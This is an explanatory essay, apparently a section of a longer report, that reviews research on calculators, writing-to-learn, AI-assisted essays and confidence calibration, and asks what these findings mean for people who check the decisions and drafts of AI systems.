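Most of the evidence comes from American experiments in which some classes used calculators in mathematics lessons and others didn't. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 such studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington combined 54 more in 2003. The most recent review of this evidence appears to be EEF's *Maths Evidence Review* (2018), which a team of researchers wrote for the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity. It relies on the same two meta-analyses and gives their results as effect sizes, where a positive number favours the pupils who had used calculators in lessons:

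| What the studies measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, with no calculator in the test | 0.14 SD | −0.02 SD |
| Calculation, with a calculator in the test | 0.64 SD | 0.41 SD |
| Problem solving | 0.20 SD | 0.22 SD |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 SD | 0.20 SD |

The first row shows that the critics' main prediction was wrong for the average pupil. In Hembree and Dessart's analysis, a pupil in the middle of the class who used calculators in lessons would have moved ahead of about 55% of the class on a test without them. In Ellington's, using calculators in lessons made practically no difference to results on such tests. The reformers were right that problem solving would improve, but the gain was small. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, also found benefits for calculation but hardly any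 for understanding.

The table also shows that testing people with the tool in hand can be misleading. In Hembree and Dessart's analysis, a school that allowed calculators in its tests would have measured a gain more than four times as large as the one that remained when students were tested without them. Most of the measured gain was better performance with the calculator rather than learning.

The two meta-analyses agree closely, but they are not fully independent. Both grew out of doctoral dissertations supervised by Dessart: Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984) and Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000). Ellington based her method on Hembree's, so a flaw in that method could have affected both.

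Grade 4, when American pupils are nine or ten, was an exception to this average. Pupils who had used calculators did worse without them than pupils who had not, by 0.15 SD. That would put a pupil from the middle of the class behind about 56% of it. The result rests on seven studies, and checking many grades separately is likely to produce one bad result by chance. But American schools generally expected pupils of this age to master their multiplication facts, so this is also when a calculator could most easily replace practice they needed. In an international comparison described in EEF's review, countries with unrestricted calculator use had lower scores than countries that banned calculators among nine- and ten-year-olds, but higher scores among 13- and 14-year-olds. This only weakly supports the Grade 4 result, because countries differ in many other ways.

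In most of these experiments, pupils used calculators alongside ordinary mathematics teaching. Hembree and Dessart stated this as a condition of their conclusion. Their results therefore cannot show what would happen if a school stopped teaching written arithmetic, as Ralston proposed.

The Calculator-Aware Number project came closer to testing that. Kenneth Ruthven later compared pupils who had spent their whole primary schooling in project schools with pupils from other schools. The project pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent at it, and used mental methods more often and calculators less often. Cambridge Mathematics' *calculators in primary schools* likewise concludes that pupils with unrestricted access from an early age don't appear to rely on calculators.

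Ruthven's description of the lessons suggests why. Project teachers taught children to break numbers into parts, so that 47 + 38 becomes 40 + 30 and 7 + 8, and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. In the other schools, mental arithmetic meant quickfire questions, which taught children to answer at once or give up. The project children may have done well because of this mental work, and the calculators may have contributed little beyond freeing time for it. Schools that join an ambitious project may also have keener teachers than neighbouring schools.

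EEF's review rates the evidence on calculators as strong, but most of the studies Ellington analysed tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended, and too few retested them later to show whether the effects lasted. EEF recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils use them more often. A British study that followed pupils through primary school found lower attainment among those who rarely had access to calculators and among those who had access on most days. This fits EEF's advice but doesn't prove it, because teachers may give calculators more often to classes that are already struggling.

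### A calculator rigged to give wrong answers

The meta-analyses measured whether pupils could calculate, but someone overseeing a machine has to notice when its answer is wrong. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested this in three experiments with 482 American university students, who thought they were trying out a tutoring program. The students answered six mathematics problems, or nine in the later experiments, with an optional on-screen calculator.

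In the first experiment, half of the 240 students had a calculator that worked properly. The other half had one that added 15% to the correct answer on the third and fifth problems. For the third problem, some students had to work out how old their grandmother was in 1994 if she was born in 1942, while others saw only the subtraction, 1,994 − 1,942. The answer is 52, but the rigged calculator displayed 60. For the fifth, students had to find either the price of one credit hour when 12 cost $6,766 or just the answer to 6,766 ÷ 12.

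LaCour and colleagues measured suspicion in three ways. They recorded whether a student typed the whole problem into the calculator, saw the wrong answer and gave the right one instead. They also recorded whether the student typed in the calculation at least twice. At the end, they invited comments on the experience and looked for complaints about the calculator. They used the first two measures to calculate a suspicion rate for each problem among students who had used the calculator for it.

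Few students were suspicious, so the next two experiments, with 120 and 122 students, raised the error from 15% to 120%. They also included one product with the wrong sign and another that was 3 too high. The third experiment offered a prize for doing well.

| Problem | Right answer | Displayed answer | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment (with prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
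| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60, later 114 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648, later about 1,240 | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | not included | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | not included | 26% | 38% |

These percentages follow from the paper's counts of students, which don't always match its printed percentages.

The well-known version of one result is slightly wrong. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported that 47% of students showed no suspicion when told that a woman born in 1945 was 114 years old in 1994. That figure isn't in the paper, which reports that 34 of 87 students (39%) showed no suspicion in the second experiment and 43 of 96 (45%) in the third. Both groups include students who saw only the subtraction. Those who read about a grandmother were more likely to be suspicious, so the share of them who accepted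 an age of 114 was probably lower than these figures. The birth year 1945 appears once in the paper, but an answer of 114 fits only 1942.

Even with these corrections, many students let a very large error pass. The table may overstate how many students caught errors, because the suspicious group includes students who re-entered the problem, got the same wrong answer and perhaps accepted it. But the percentages also leave out everyone who solved a problem without the calculator. In the second experiment, 48 of the 120 students did so for −9 × −7, and they may have been the most likely to see that −63 was wrong.

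The story about the grandmother made no clear difference in the first experiment but a large one in the other two, probably because a grandmother can easily be 60, while hardly anyone lives to 114. A concrete problem helps when the reader knows something about the world that contradicts the answer. The price of a credit hour was harder to judge, since $1,240 isn't absurd. A student could still have rejected it by multiplying back, because 12 hours at over $1,200 each would cost more than $14,000, but the question gave the total as $6,766.

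Students took a 28-question numeracy test covering topics such as risk, fractions, probability and estimation. In all three experiments, those with higher scores were more likely to become suspicious of a wrong answer, but they were just as likely as the others to use the calculator, even for −9 × −7. Numerate students may be more careful in general, so the experiments don't prove that teaching someone more mathematics would make them notice more errors.

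Offering a prize did not make students more suspicious of the calculator. In the third experiment, LaCour and colleagues told students that 12 of the top 15% would win a $5 gift card. Scores on the numeracy test were about half a standard deviation higher than in the first two experiments, but suspicion was no more common than in the second. The students seem to have worked harder on the questions without doubting the calculator more. But the prize was small, and the comparison was with earlier groups of students. Someone whose job or benefits depended on the answer might check more carefully.

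Even people who are good at estimating may defer to a calculator that is wrong. In earlier experiments, researchers had good estimators, both pupils and adults, check their estimates on a calculator rigged to give wrong answers. Most accepted its answer and assumed that they had made the mistake. People with number sense can notice that an answer is wrong, but they also have to be willing to trust their own judgment. LaCour and colleagues cite two other studies that used rigged calculators to see how far numerate people defer to them: a 1984 report by Robert Reys and colleagues and a 1998 study of college students by Bob Glasgow and Barbara Reys.

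Mark LaCour told Times Higher Education that today's students have had less practice doing simple sums by hand than earlier generations. The experiments didn't compare generations, so they can't show that growing up with calculators caused the errors. LaCour and colleagues list several newer studies that link frequent calculator use with weaker mathematical skills, but weaker students may use calculators more. They also point out that nobody can now run a controlled experiment on this because nearly everyone has a calculator. Researchers may soon have the same problem comparing children who grow up with and without AI.

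### How an estimate catches an error

Suppose someone multiplies 4.2 by 19.7 and the calculator displays 827.4. Rounding both numbers gives 4 × 20 = 80, so the displayed answer is about ten times too large. The right answer is 82.74, and the user has probably put a decimal point in the wrong place. She can spot the error without working out the exact answer if she knows that 4 × 2 is 8 and that making one number ten times larger makes the product ten times larger. According to EEF's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, pupils who can't recall such number facts may also have difficulty with harder mathematics later.

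A rough estimate misses smaller errors. Rounding 4.2 × 19.7 to 4 × 20 gives 80, so if someone copies the answer, 82.74, into a report as 87.24, it still looks close enough. Checking the last digit doesn't help either, because 2 × 7 is 14 and both versions end in 4. A slightly better estimate reveals the mistake, because 4.2 × 20 is 84 and 19.7 is less than 20, so the answer must be below 84. People who are better at mental arithmetic can therefore catch smaller errors.

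Sometimes a limit is easier to find than an estimate. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic* (Levin, 1981) gives the example of someone who adds ten amounts, each below $1.00, and gets $110.40. The total can't reach $10. Similarly, 0.5 × 0.9 is half of 0.9, so it can't be 3.45. Most of the students who used the rigged calculator for that problem could easily have halved 0.9 if asked, but they showed no sign of checking the answer. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it and rarely examined it afterwards.

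Readers can use estimation to check written claims as well as sums. Suppose an AI system drafts a policy brief in which free bus travel for 500,000 people costs the city $2 million a year. Dividing one figure by the other gives a reader $4 per person a year, about the price of one or two journeys. She then has a reason to ask whether most of the cost has been left out, or whether the figure is based on hardly anyone taking the bus. The division is easy, but she has to think of doing it and know roughly what a bus fare is.

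The Calculator-Aware Number project weakens the case for keeping written arithmetic, such as long division, to build number sense, since its pupils became better at arithmetic with less teaching of written methods. It supports teaching mental arithmetic and estimation more than the written procedures that critics of calculators often defended. Those critics could still be right that pupils need the procedures for algebra, but that is a separate argument. Schools could give some classes extra written arithmetic and others extra estimation for a term, then test a few months later whether pupils notice when a rigged calculator gives wrong answers.

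### How far AI resembles a calculator

People who are relaxed about AI in schools argue that calculators caused a similar panic and did little harm. The comparison is partly reasonable, but AI systems differ from calculators in how reliable they are, how much of a task they take over, who sets up the problem, and whether they can produce arguments for their answers.

A calculator almost always gives the right answer to the calculation it receives, but it can mislead people who don't know how it works. Many cheap models give 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 because they carry out each operation as it is typed, while the usual order of operations gives 14. Zheng's *Impacts of Using Calculators in Learning Mathematics* lists misleading output among several ways calculators can harm learning. But users can learn these few quirks once and then rely on the machine. An AI system, by contrast, can be right about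 one case and wrong about another that looks the same, even when the question is clear.

This affects how sensible it is to defer to the machine. Suppose a benefits official gets 95% of sums right in her head, and her calculator makes one error in a million. Over a million sums, the calculator will be right and she will be wrong about 50,000 times, while the reverse will happen about once. She should nearly always believe the calculator, as most people did in the rigged experiments. Now suppose she also decides 95% of appeals correctly, and an AI tool decides 90% correctly, the minimum in Nevada's contract. If their errors are independent, then in 1,000 appeals she will be right and the tool wrong 95 times, and the tool will be right and she will be wrong 45 times. When only one of them is right, it will be her about 68% of the time:

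95 ÷ (95 + 45) ≈ 68%

If she defers to the tool as she has learned to defer to a calculator, she will usually be wrong. But if the tool improves until it decides 99% of appeals correctly, she will be right in only about 16% of these disagreements, so deferring will usually be the better choice. A habit of trust or distrust that suits one tool can be badly wrong for another.

A calculator also does less of a pupil's work than an AI system can. It takes over one step of a problem and leaves the pupil to read the question, choose a method and interpret the answer. The reformers of the 1980s relied on this when they promised that pupils would have more time for problem solving. An AI system can do the problem solving too, as well as essays and history homework. Pupils with calculators still practised reasoning because the machine couldn't do it for them, whereas pupils with AI get that practice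 only if the teacher arranges it or they choose it themselves. The Calculator-Aware Number project shows that children can learn to regulate their own use of a machine, but those children could use their calculators to skip only the arithmetic.

A calculator user also has to set up the problem. To find a 15% tip on a $21 bill, she has to know to multiply 21 by 0.15. LaCour and colleagues found that roughly 15% of their students didn't know how to do this. A calculator can't help a student who doesn't know what to type, but she at least discovers that she is stuck. An AI system accepts the question in ordinary words and returns $3.15, so neither she nor her teacher learns that she can't set up the problem.

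Students can use a calculator to avoid some of the work of understanding a problem. In a small study, Samuel King and Carol Robinson gave engineering students a question about a sine wave with four possible answers. *Students may rely on calculators to bypass a more holistic understanding* (2012) reports that more than half the students tried values on their calculators to see which answer fitted, and that none of these students sketched the wave. They could get the right answer this way with little understanding. In the University of Pittsburgh's *The Aftermath of Calculator Use in College Classrooms*, King said that teachers can't assume calculators are helping students grasp the core ideas.

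Students can also make errors when setting up a problem. LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25² with a calculator that worked properly. By the usual convention the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative. Only 7 of 120 students got it right in the second experiment and 9 of 122 in the third. Most squared 5.25 correctly but then gave a positive answer, because they thought two minus signs cancelled out. An estimate wouldn't have helped them, since 27.56 is about the right size. An AI system could well have prevented this mistake by recognising the notation. But it might also misread what a user wants, and the user would need to understand the problem well enough to notice that it had answered a different question.

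The last difference is that an AI system can explain its answer. A calculator shows 114 without an explanation, so nothing on the screen counters what the user knows about how long people live. An AI system that overstates what a claimant owes can add a paragraph about the rules it applied, and a reader who doubted the figure may conclude that the rules are more complicated than she thought. In medicine, as noted earlier, such explanations have sometimes increased people's trust in wrong advice.

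Reasons can also make errors easier to find. If the system shows that it multiplied a weekly benefit of $500 by 80 weeks, a claimant who received eight weeks of payments can point to the exact mistake. From a bare total of $40,000, she could tell only that something was wrong. A student can also ask an AI system why −5.25² is negative. Researchers have begun to pool studies of such uses in mathematics, as in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Effectively Enhance Students’ Mathematics Learning Outcomes?*. But the explanation helps the claimant only if she checks its steps. If she takes it as reassurance, she may be worse off than with the bare total, which she could at least see was wrong.

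## Writing as a way of learning and reasoning

Outside mathematics, schools have taught pupils to reason largely through written work, and AI can now write a passable essay on almost any school topic in under a minute. Some writing is thinking, but pupils can also fill a page without thinking much, so the argument often made for keeping essays, that writing is thinking, is only partly right. The measured benefits of writing for learning are also small.

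### Four activities with one name

People use the word "writing" for at least four activities:

- forming letters, by hand or on a keyboard, and spelling the words
- producing a text that is clear, organised and suited to its reader
- working out an argument
- learning a subject by writing about it, which researchers call writing to learn

A pupil who writes a history essay does all four at once, so it's hard to tell what she would lose if a machine took over one of them. But people can do some of them without the others. A pupil with a broken wrist who dictates her essay works out the argument without writing by hand. An official who turns somebody else's decision into a polite letter produces a text without having to argue anything.

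Spellcheckers and dictation software took over part of the first activity long ago. Chatbots can take over the second completely, and a pupil who asks for a finished essay hands over the other two as well. The last two matter most for overseeing AI. A referee needs to know the subject and see whether the reasons in a draft support its conclusion, but she has much less need to write elegantly, since the tool already does that.

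### Knowledge-telling and knowledge-transforming

The first two activities could still matter if people can't work out an argument without struggling to put it into words. The psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia studied how children and adults write, and described two processes in *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987). In knowledge-telling, the writer recalls something about the topic, writes it down, and uses it as a cue for the next thing. In knowledge-transforming, the writer works out what to believe while also working out how to present it to a reader, and trouble with either one keeps making the writer reconsider the other.

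Suppose a teacher asks whether the school should ban phones at lunchtime. One pupil writes that phones are distracting, that some pupils use them for bullying, that parents may need to reach their children, and that there are good points on both sides. She stops when she runs out of things to say. Another pupil also starts by writing that phones are distracting, but then tries to explain why. He realises that there are no lessons at lunchtime to be distracted from, and that his real objection is that his friends no longer talk to each other. He rewrites the opening, and then has to ask whether a ban would make them talk.

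The second pupil has tested whether a reason supports a conclusion, as a claimant has to do with a ruling, while the first has practised spelling and sentences. If most of a class writes like the first pupil, the class loses less reasoning practice by outsourcing the essay to a chatbot than defenders of the essay suppose. If a friend had asked the second pupil, "Distracted from what?", he might also have reached the same point in conversation.

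### The modest benefits of writing to learn

To find out whether writing helps pupils learn, researchers have for decades added writing to ordinary lessons and then tested pupils on the subject. *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004) combined results from 48 programmes and found a small average benefit. Viechtbauer has published the data in *Studies on the Effectiveness of Writing-to-Learn Interventions*, and a standard analysis of them gives an average gain of about 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 59% of it. The effects varied a good deal, and the same analysis suggests that perhaps one in six programmes did slight harm.

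Writing-to-learn programmes worked better when they ran for longer and when they included metacognitive prompts, which ask students to write about their own understanding, for example by explaining what still confuses them. They worked less well in grades 6 to 8 (ages 11 to 14) and when each assignment took longer. These results favour short pieces of writing spread over many weeks, which makes this research awkward evidence for defending the long essay.

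A newer meta-analysis of 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12 found a slightly larger benefit (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020, *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics*). Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a review for teachers, gives the average gain among the 6,235 pupils as 0.30 SD. The gain was much the same in science (0.31), social studies (0.31) and mathematics (0.32). The meta-analysis left out studies that gave the writing group more time on the subject, so extra study time shouldn't explain the gain.

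Clearing House Unterricht also lists the results for different kinds of study. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain each average is:

| Kind of study | Studies | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 31 | 0.21 SD | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| No random assignment | 25 | 0.42 SD | 0.24 to 0.59 |
| With metacognitive prompts | 30 | 0.40 SD | 0.26 to 0.55 |
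| Without metacognitive prompts | 25 | 0.15 SD | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| Pupils wrote arguments | 7 | 0.42 SD | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| Pupils wrote informational texts | 18 | 0.34 SD | 0.09 to 0.60 |
| Open-ended test | 13 | 0.38 SD | 0.16 to 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice test | 15 | 0.10 SD | −0.16 to 0.35 |

Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay could not rule out chance for any of these differences, so teachers can't use the table to choose a kind of writing. The first row deserves the most weight because random assignment is the best protection against comparing keen classes with ordinary ones. The benefit in that row is about 0.2 SD, close to the older estimate. Given the last two rows, some of the gain may have come from pupils getting used to putting answers into words, which helps on a test that requires written answers.

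Single studies can report much larger effects. In one, 73 tenth-grade biology pupils wrote a textbook article explaining a topic in biotechnology to younger children. Half then rewrote their ideas as a short newspaper article, while the others spent the same time doing worksheets or copying from the board. Eight weeks later, the pupils who had written both articles were ahead by 1.09 SD. They may have benefited from explaining the same idea twice to different readers, which resembles knowledge-transforming. But each group had only two classes, so one unusually good class could have produced much of the difference.

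Writing about a text seems to help people understand it. *Writing to Read* (Graham and Hebert) found that pupils who wrote about what they had read gained about 0.40 SD on standardised reading tests, across 11 experiments. Teaching pupils how to write improved their reading comprehension by less, about 0.18 SD in 12 experiments. *Reading for Writing* (Graham, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which combined 54 experiments with 5,018 students, found that teaching students to read better also improved their writing. A school that assigned fewer essays could therefore maintain some of its students' writing ability through reading, though probably not all of it.

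Teaching pupils to write well produces larger gains than using writing to teach them another subject. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Writing Next* (2007), by Steve Graham and Dolores Perin, reviewed experiments with pupils in grades 4 to 12. Teaching explicit strategies for planning, drafting and revising improved the quality of pupils' writing by 0.82 standard deviations (SD) across 20 studies. A looser approach, in which pupils write repeated drafts for real readers, improved it by 0.32 SD across 21 studies. Pupils taught grammar wrote worse than pupils taught in other ways, by 0.32 SD across 11 studies. Using writing to teach a subject improved pupils' knowledge of that subject by only 0.23 SD across 26 studies.

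These figures probably overstate the benefits of writing lessons. The Texas Center for Learning Disabilities notes that a similar meta-analysis for younger pupils included few randomised experiments, and that these tended to show smaller gains. Many of the studies compared a new programme with whatever the school normally did, which may have been very little. The gains are also in the quality of texts, and a chatbot can now write good texts for anyone. Strategy lessons remain useful for oversight only if planning and revising an essay also improves its reasoning. Scores for writing quality don't separate reasoning from style.

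### Undergraduates who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who could use AI while writing an essay learned more than those who could not, the opposite of what we would expect if people learn by doing the writing themselves. The researchers gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an analytical essay on it. About half the students, chosen at random, could use AI and had ChatGPT open on their computers. The others could search the web but not use AI. Everyone took a short test immediately afterwards, and a week later they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

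Students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions on the first test correctly. Students with AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 SD. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about three-quarters of their original lead, but this was also 0.27 SD because scores on the second test were less spread out. Given the size of the experiment, the true effect could plausibly be from almost nothing to 0.5 SD. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, which could account for up to a third of their immediate lead. Students with the lowest grades or admission-test scores gained hardly anything.

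The AI group spent as long on the task as the others but gave about five percentage points less of that time to drafting, editing and note-taking, and about four points more to reading and searching. So the students who wrote less learned slightly more. This is only weak evidence against the strongest version of the claim that writing is thinking, because everyone still wrote an essay and the shift amounted to less than two minutes.

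What students used the chatbot for may have mattered more. Contractor and Reyes had a language model read the chat logs and sort the students who used AI by whether it had mainly worked with them, for example by explaining concepts, or had done the work for them, usually by drafting. The table shows how far each group was ahead of the students without AI:

| Measure | AI worked with the student | AI did the work |
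|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 0.44 SD | 0.33 SD |
| Test a week later | 0.29 SD | 0.19 SD |
| Quality of the essay written with AI available | 0.05 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Quality of the unaided essay a week later | 0.22 SD | 0.02 SD |

Students who had AI do the work produced much better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they had to write alone. A teacher who saw only the first essays would have concluded that these students were learning the most.

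But the students chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked it to draft may already have been less interested in the topic. Only about two dozen students did this, so their later test scores could easily differ from the other group's by chance. They also did no worse a week later than students who had never had AI. The experiment shows that outsourcing an essay can yield a gain that doesn't last, but not that doing so once makes anyone a worse writer.

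### Better essays without more knowledge

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) divided 117 university students into four groups, which revised an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert, writing tools or no one. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but they did not learn detectably more about the subject than the others and were no better at applying it to something new. Records of students' on-screen activity suggested that those using ChatGPT monitored their own work less, which is the "laziness" in the title.

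The groups were too small to rule out an effect of ChatGPT on knowledge. With about 29 students in each, an effect would have to be around three-quarters of a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected. The experiment would probably have missed a gain as large as the one at Middlebury, or a loss of the same size. It gives firmer evidence that students can hand in a much better essay without a matching gain in what they know.

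### The brain-wave study and its critics

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely reported experiment on AI and writing, and one of the weakest. In it, 54 people wrote essays while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools. Each wrote three 20-minute essays, in separate sessions, on questions such as whether people should always think before they speak. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

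Kosmyna and colleagues based the phrase "cognitive debt" largely on a fourth session, held months after the first with only 18 participants. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided from the start, so relying on the chatbot may have left them less engaged even after they stopped using it.

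There are simpler explanations. Everyone in the fourth session wrote about a topic they had already covered. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the neuroscientist Adam Green said this may draw on different mental resources from writing about a new one. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already done so three times. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have needed some people to repeat a topic with the same tool as before.

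In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is stricter than the usual 80%, but some of the analyses by topic used only two to four essays per group. They also point out that the original paper contradicts itself about the fourth session. Its results section reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group, but its discussion reports the reverse. They also find it unclear how the researchers corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests, many of which would look significant by chance.

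Stanković and colleagues also question what the measurements mean. Weaker connectivity could reflect lower motivation or a different strategy, and Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. Reciting a sentence from an essay is a poor test of whether the writer understood the argument. The search-engine group could quote their essays just as well as the group without tools could, so using a tool did not in itself impair memory.

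It is believable and unsurprising that ChatGPT users quoted their own essays poorly, because people tend not to remember sentences they didn't write. This could matter for oversight, since a referee who can't recall what she signed yesterday is less likely to notice that today's draft contradicts it. But participants wrote about general opinions and had no body of facts to learn, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT reduced anyone's knowledge of a subject.

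### Why the results don't conflict

The results of these experiments seem to conflict mainly because some measure performance with AI and others measure learning. At Middlebury, essays written with AI were barely better on average, but the students knew more afterwards. In the experiment by Fan, Tang and colleagues, the essays improved but knowledge didn't detectably change. Both results can hold because a good essay can come from the student's knowledge or from the chatbot's.

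The average result also depends on how many students outsource the essay to a chatbot. Suppose that asking the chatbot for explanations raises a student's later score by 0.4 SD, and having it write the essay lowers the score by 0.2 SD. A class that splits evenly between the two gains 0.1 SD on average. If 80% of the class outsource, the class loses 0.08 SD on average, even with the same chatbot and assignment. Two careful experiments could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about "the effect of AI" because their students or tasks differed.

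Students in the Middlebury laboratory had little else to do, so those who saved effort on drafting put it into reading. Contractor and Reyes warn that students at home may use AI just to finish sooner, so the effects of outsourcing homework have to be studied outside a supervised room. The chatbot was also GPT-4o, which writes and explains much less well than the models of late 2026. Better models could teach more to a student who asks questions, but they also make it easier to hand in an essay without reading it.

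### Do people need to write well to contest a decision?

No participant in these experiments or meta-analyses contested an AI decision, so the claim that writing lessons would help someone do so is an inference from what contesting involves.

The Nevada claimant whose ruling wrongly states that she resigned could ask a chatbot to write her appeal. It might produce a letter arguing that she had good cause to resign because her employer had cut her hours. The letter would be better written than anything she could manage, but it would concede that she resigned, which is the point she most needs to dispute. To notice this, she has to see that her case depends on whether she resigned at all. She needs to be able to work out an argument, but she can get help with the prose. That helps people who write badly, because a system of written appeals puts them at a disadvantage.

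Writing has an advantage over conversation for working out an argument. A written argument stays on the page, so its author can compare the second sentence with the ninth without holding both in working memory, and she can return to it the next day. In a conversation, she has to find flaws while someone is still talking, which is particularly hard with an AI system that can make dozens of claims in 15 minutes.

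Speech has a different advantage, because a listener can object. A pupil writing alone may miss a gap that a classmate would quickly point out. Nevada's referees also hear appeals in person, so a claimant has to be able to answer questions as well as write a letter. Abrami, Bernard and colleagues reviewed critical-thinking lessons and found that discussion seemed to help. But Graham and Hebert found that writing about a text improved comprehension more than activities such as rereading or discussing it. Neither review shows whether speech or writing better prepares pupils to contest a decision, but schools can use both. Pupils could write half a page, defend it against a classmate and then revise it. Formal debate also provides objections, but it rewards pupils for defending a side they were given, while a claimant first has to find out whether she has a case.

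Christodoulou (2025), in *Education isn't working*, argues that it would be a mistake for schools to have pupils practise editing AI drafts instead of writing, even though many of them will edit such drafts at work. She compares a lawyer correcting an AI draft to an expert plumber who glances at a tangle of pipes and fixes the problem in a minute by turning a couple of washers. The plumber took years to learn which washers to turn. Nobody would train an apprentice by having him glance at pipes all day, and in her view pupils who only edit will never learn what to look for. She also draws on research showing that the best practice for a complex skill often looks quite different from the finished performance.

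Her argument works well against replacing all writing with editing, but it is less convincing against any use of AI in the classroom, which she also opposes. The Middlebury students did less drafting when they had AI, but a week later their unaided essays were 0.30 SD better in style and clarity. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment on cover letters by Lira and colleagues, which found a 0.41 SD benefit from AI on a test a day later. A cover letter follows a formula, so a good example may teach much of the skill. But an appeal depends on the facts of one person's case, and a fluent example could just as easily lead the writer away from them.

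Pupils who edit a chatbot's essay practise style if they polish its wording, and reasoning if they have to find the step that doesn't follow. Finding that step is harder than it sounds, because pupils may go along with a fluent draft's argument before they have formed their own. Teachers could reduce that risk by having pupils spend a few minutes writing down their own conclusion and main reason before they see the draft, so that they have something to compare it with. Schools would need oral or supervised exams to know whether the reasons were the pupils' own.

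## Knowing how AI works and when to doubt it or oneself

A person checking an AI system's draft can misjudge the system or her own grasp of the subject. Schools that teach "AI literacy" mostly address the first problem, by explaining how AI works and where it fails. The second is a problem of calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often she is right. A benefits referee may know that chatbots invent court cases and still sign a bad draft because she overrates her memory of the law.

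### Confidence against accuracy

Suppose a referee judges 100 drafts and notes how sure she is of each verdict. A senior colleague later works out which verdicts were right.

| How sure she was | Drafts | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

When she is 60% sure, she is right 60% of the time. When she is 95% sure, she should expect to be wrong two or three times in 50, but she is wrong ten times. If she rechecks only the 20 verdicts she doubts, she will look again at just eight of her 27 mistakes.

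As well as being calibrated, an overseer's confidence has to be higher when she is right than when she is wrong, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. A colleague who is right 73% of the time and reports 73% confidence in every draft is perfectly calibrated, but you can't use her confidence to tell which drafts need a second look.

### Feeling that one understands

People are especially overconfident about how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.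 Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and other researchers have since found it in children and experts.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers one explanation, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. If so, pupils who use a chatbot every day may feel that they understand it because they are good at getting answers out of it. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments are another reason to have referees write down why they accept a draft, because some will discover that they can't. But the experiments measured how people rated their own understanding, not whether people who gave lower ratings made better decisions afterward.

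Looking things up can also inflate confidence. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil ran nine experiments, published in 2015, on how searching the internet affects people's view of their own knowledge. People who had just searched for explanations rated themselves better able to explain other things they had not looked up. Fisher suggests that people mistake what they can find online for what they know. Eliseev and Marsh replicated the basic result in four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023). People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the difference can't come from what they read.

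People who search for information online can learn less without realizing it. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo had people study for a quiz, either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. Across five experiments, the searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as AI supplies answers with less and less effort from the user.

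### Confidence with a chatbot at hand

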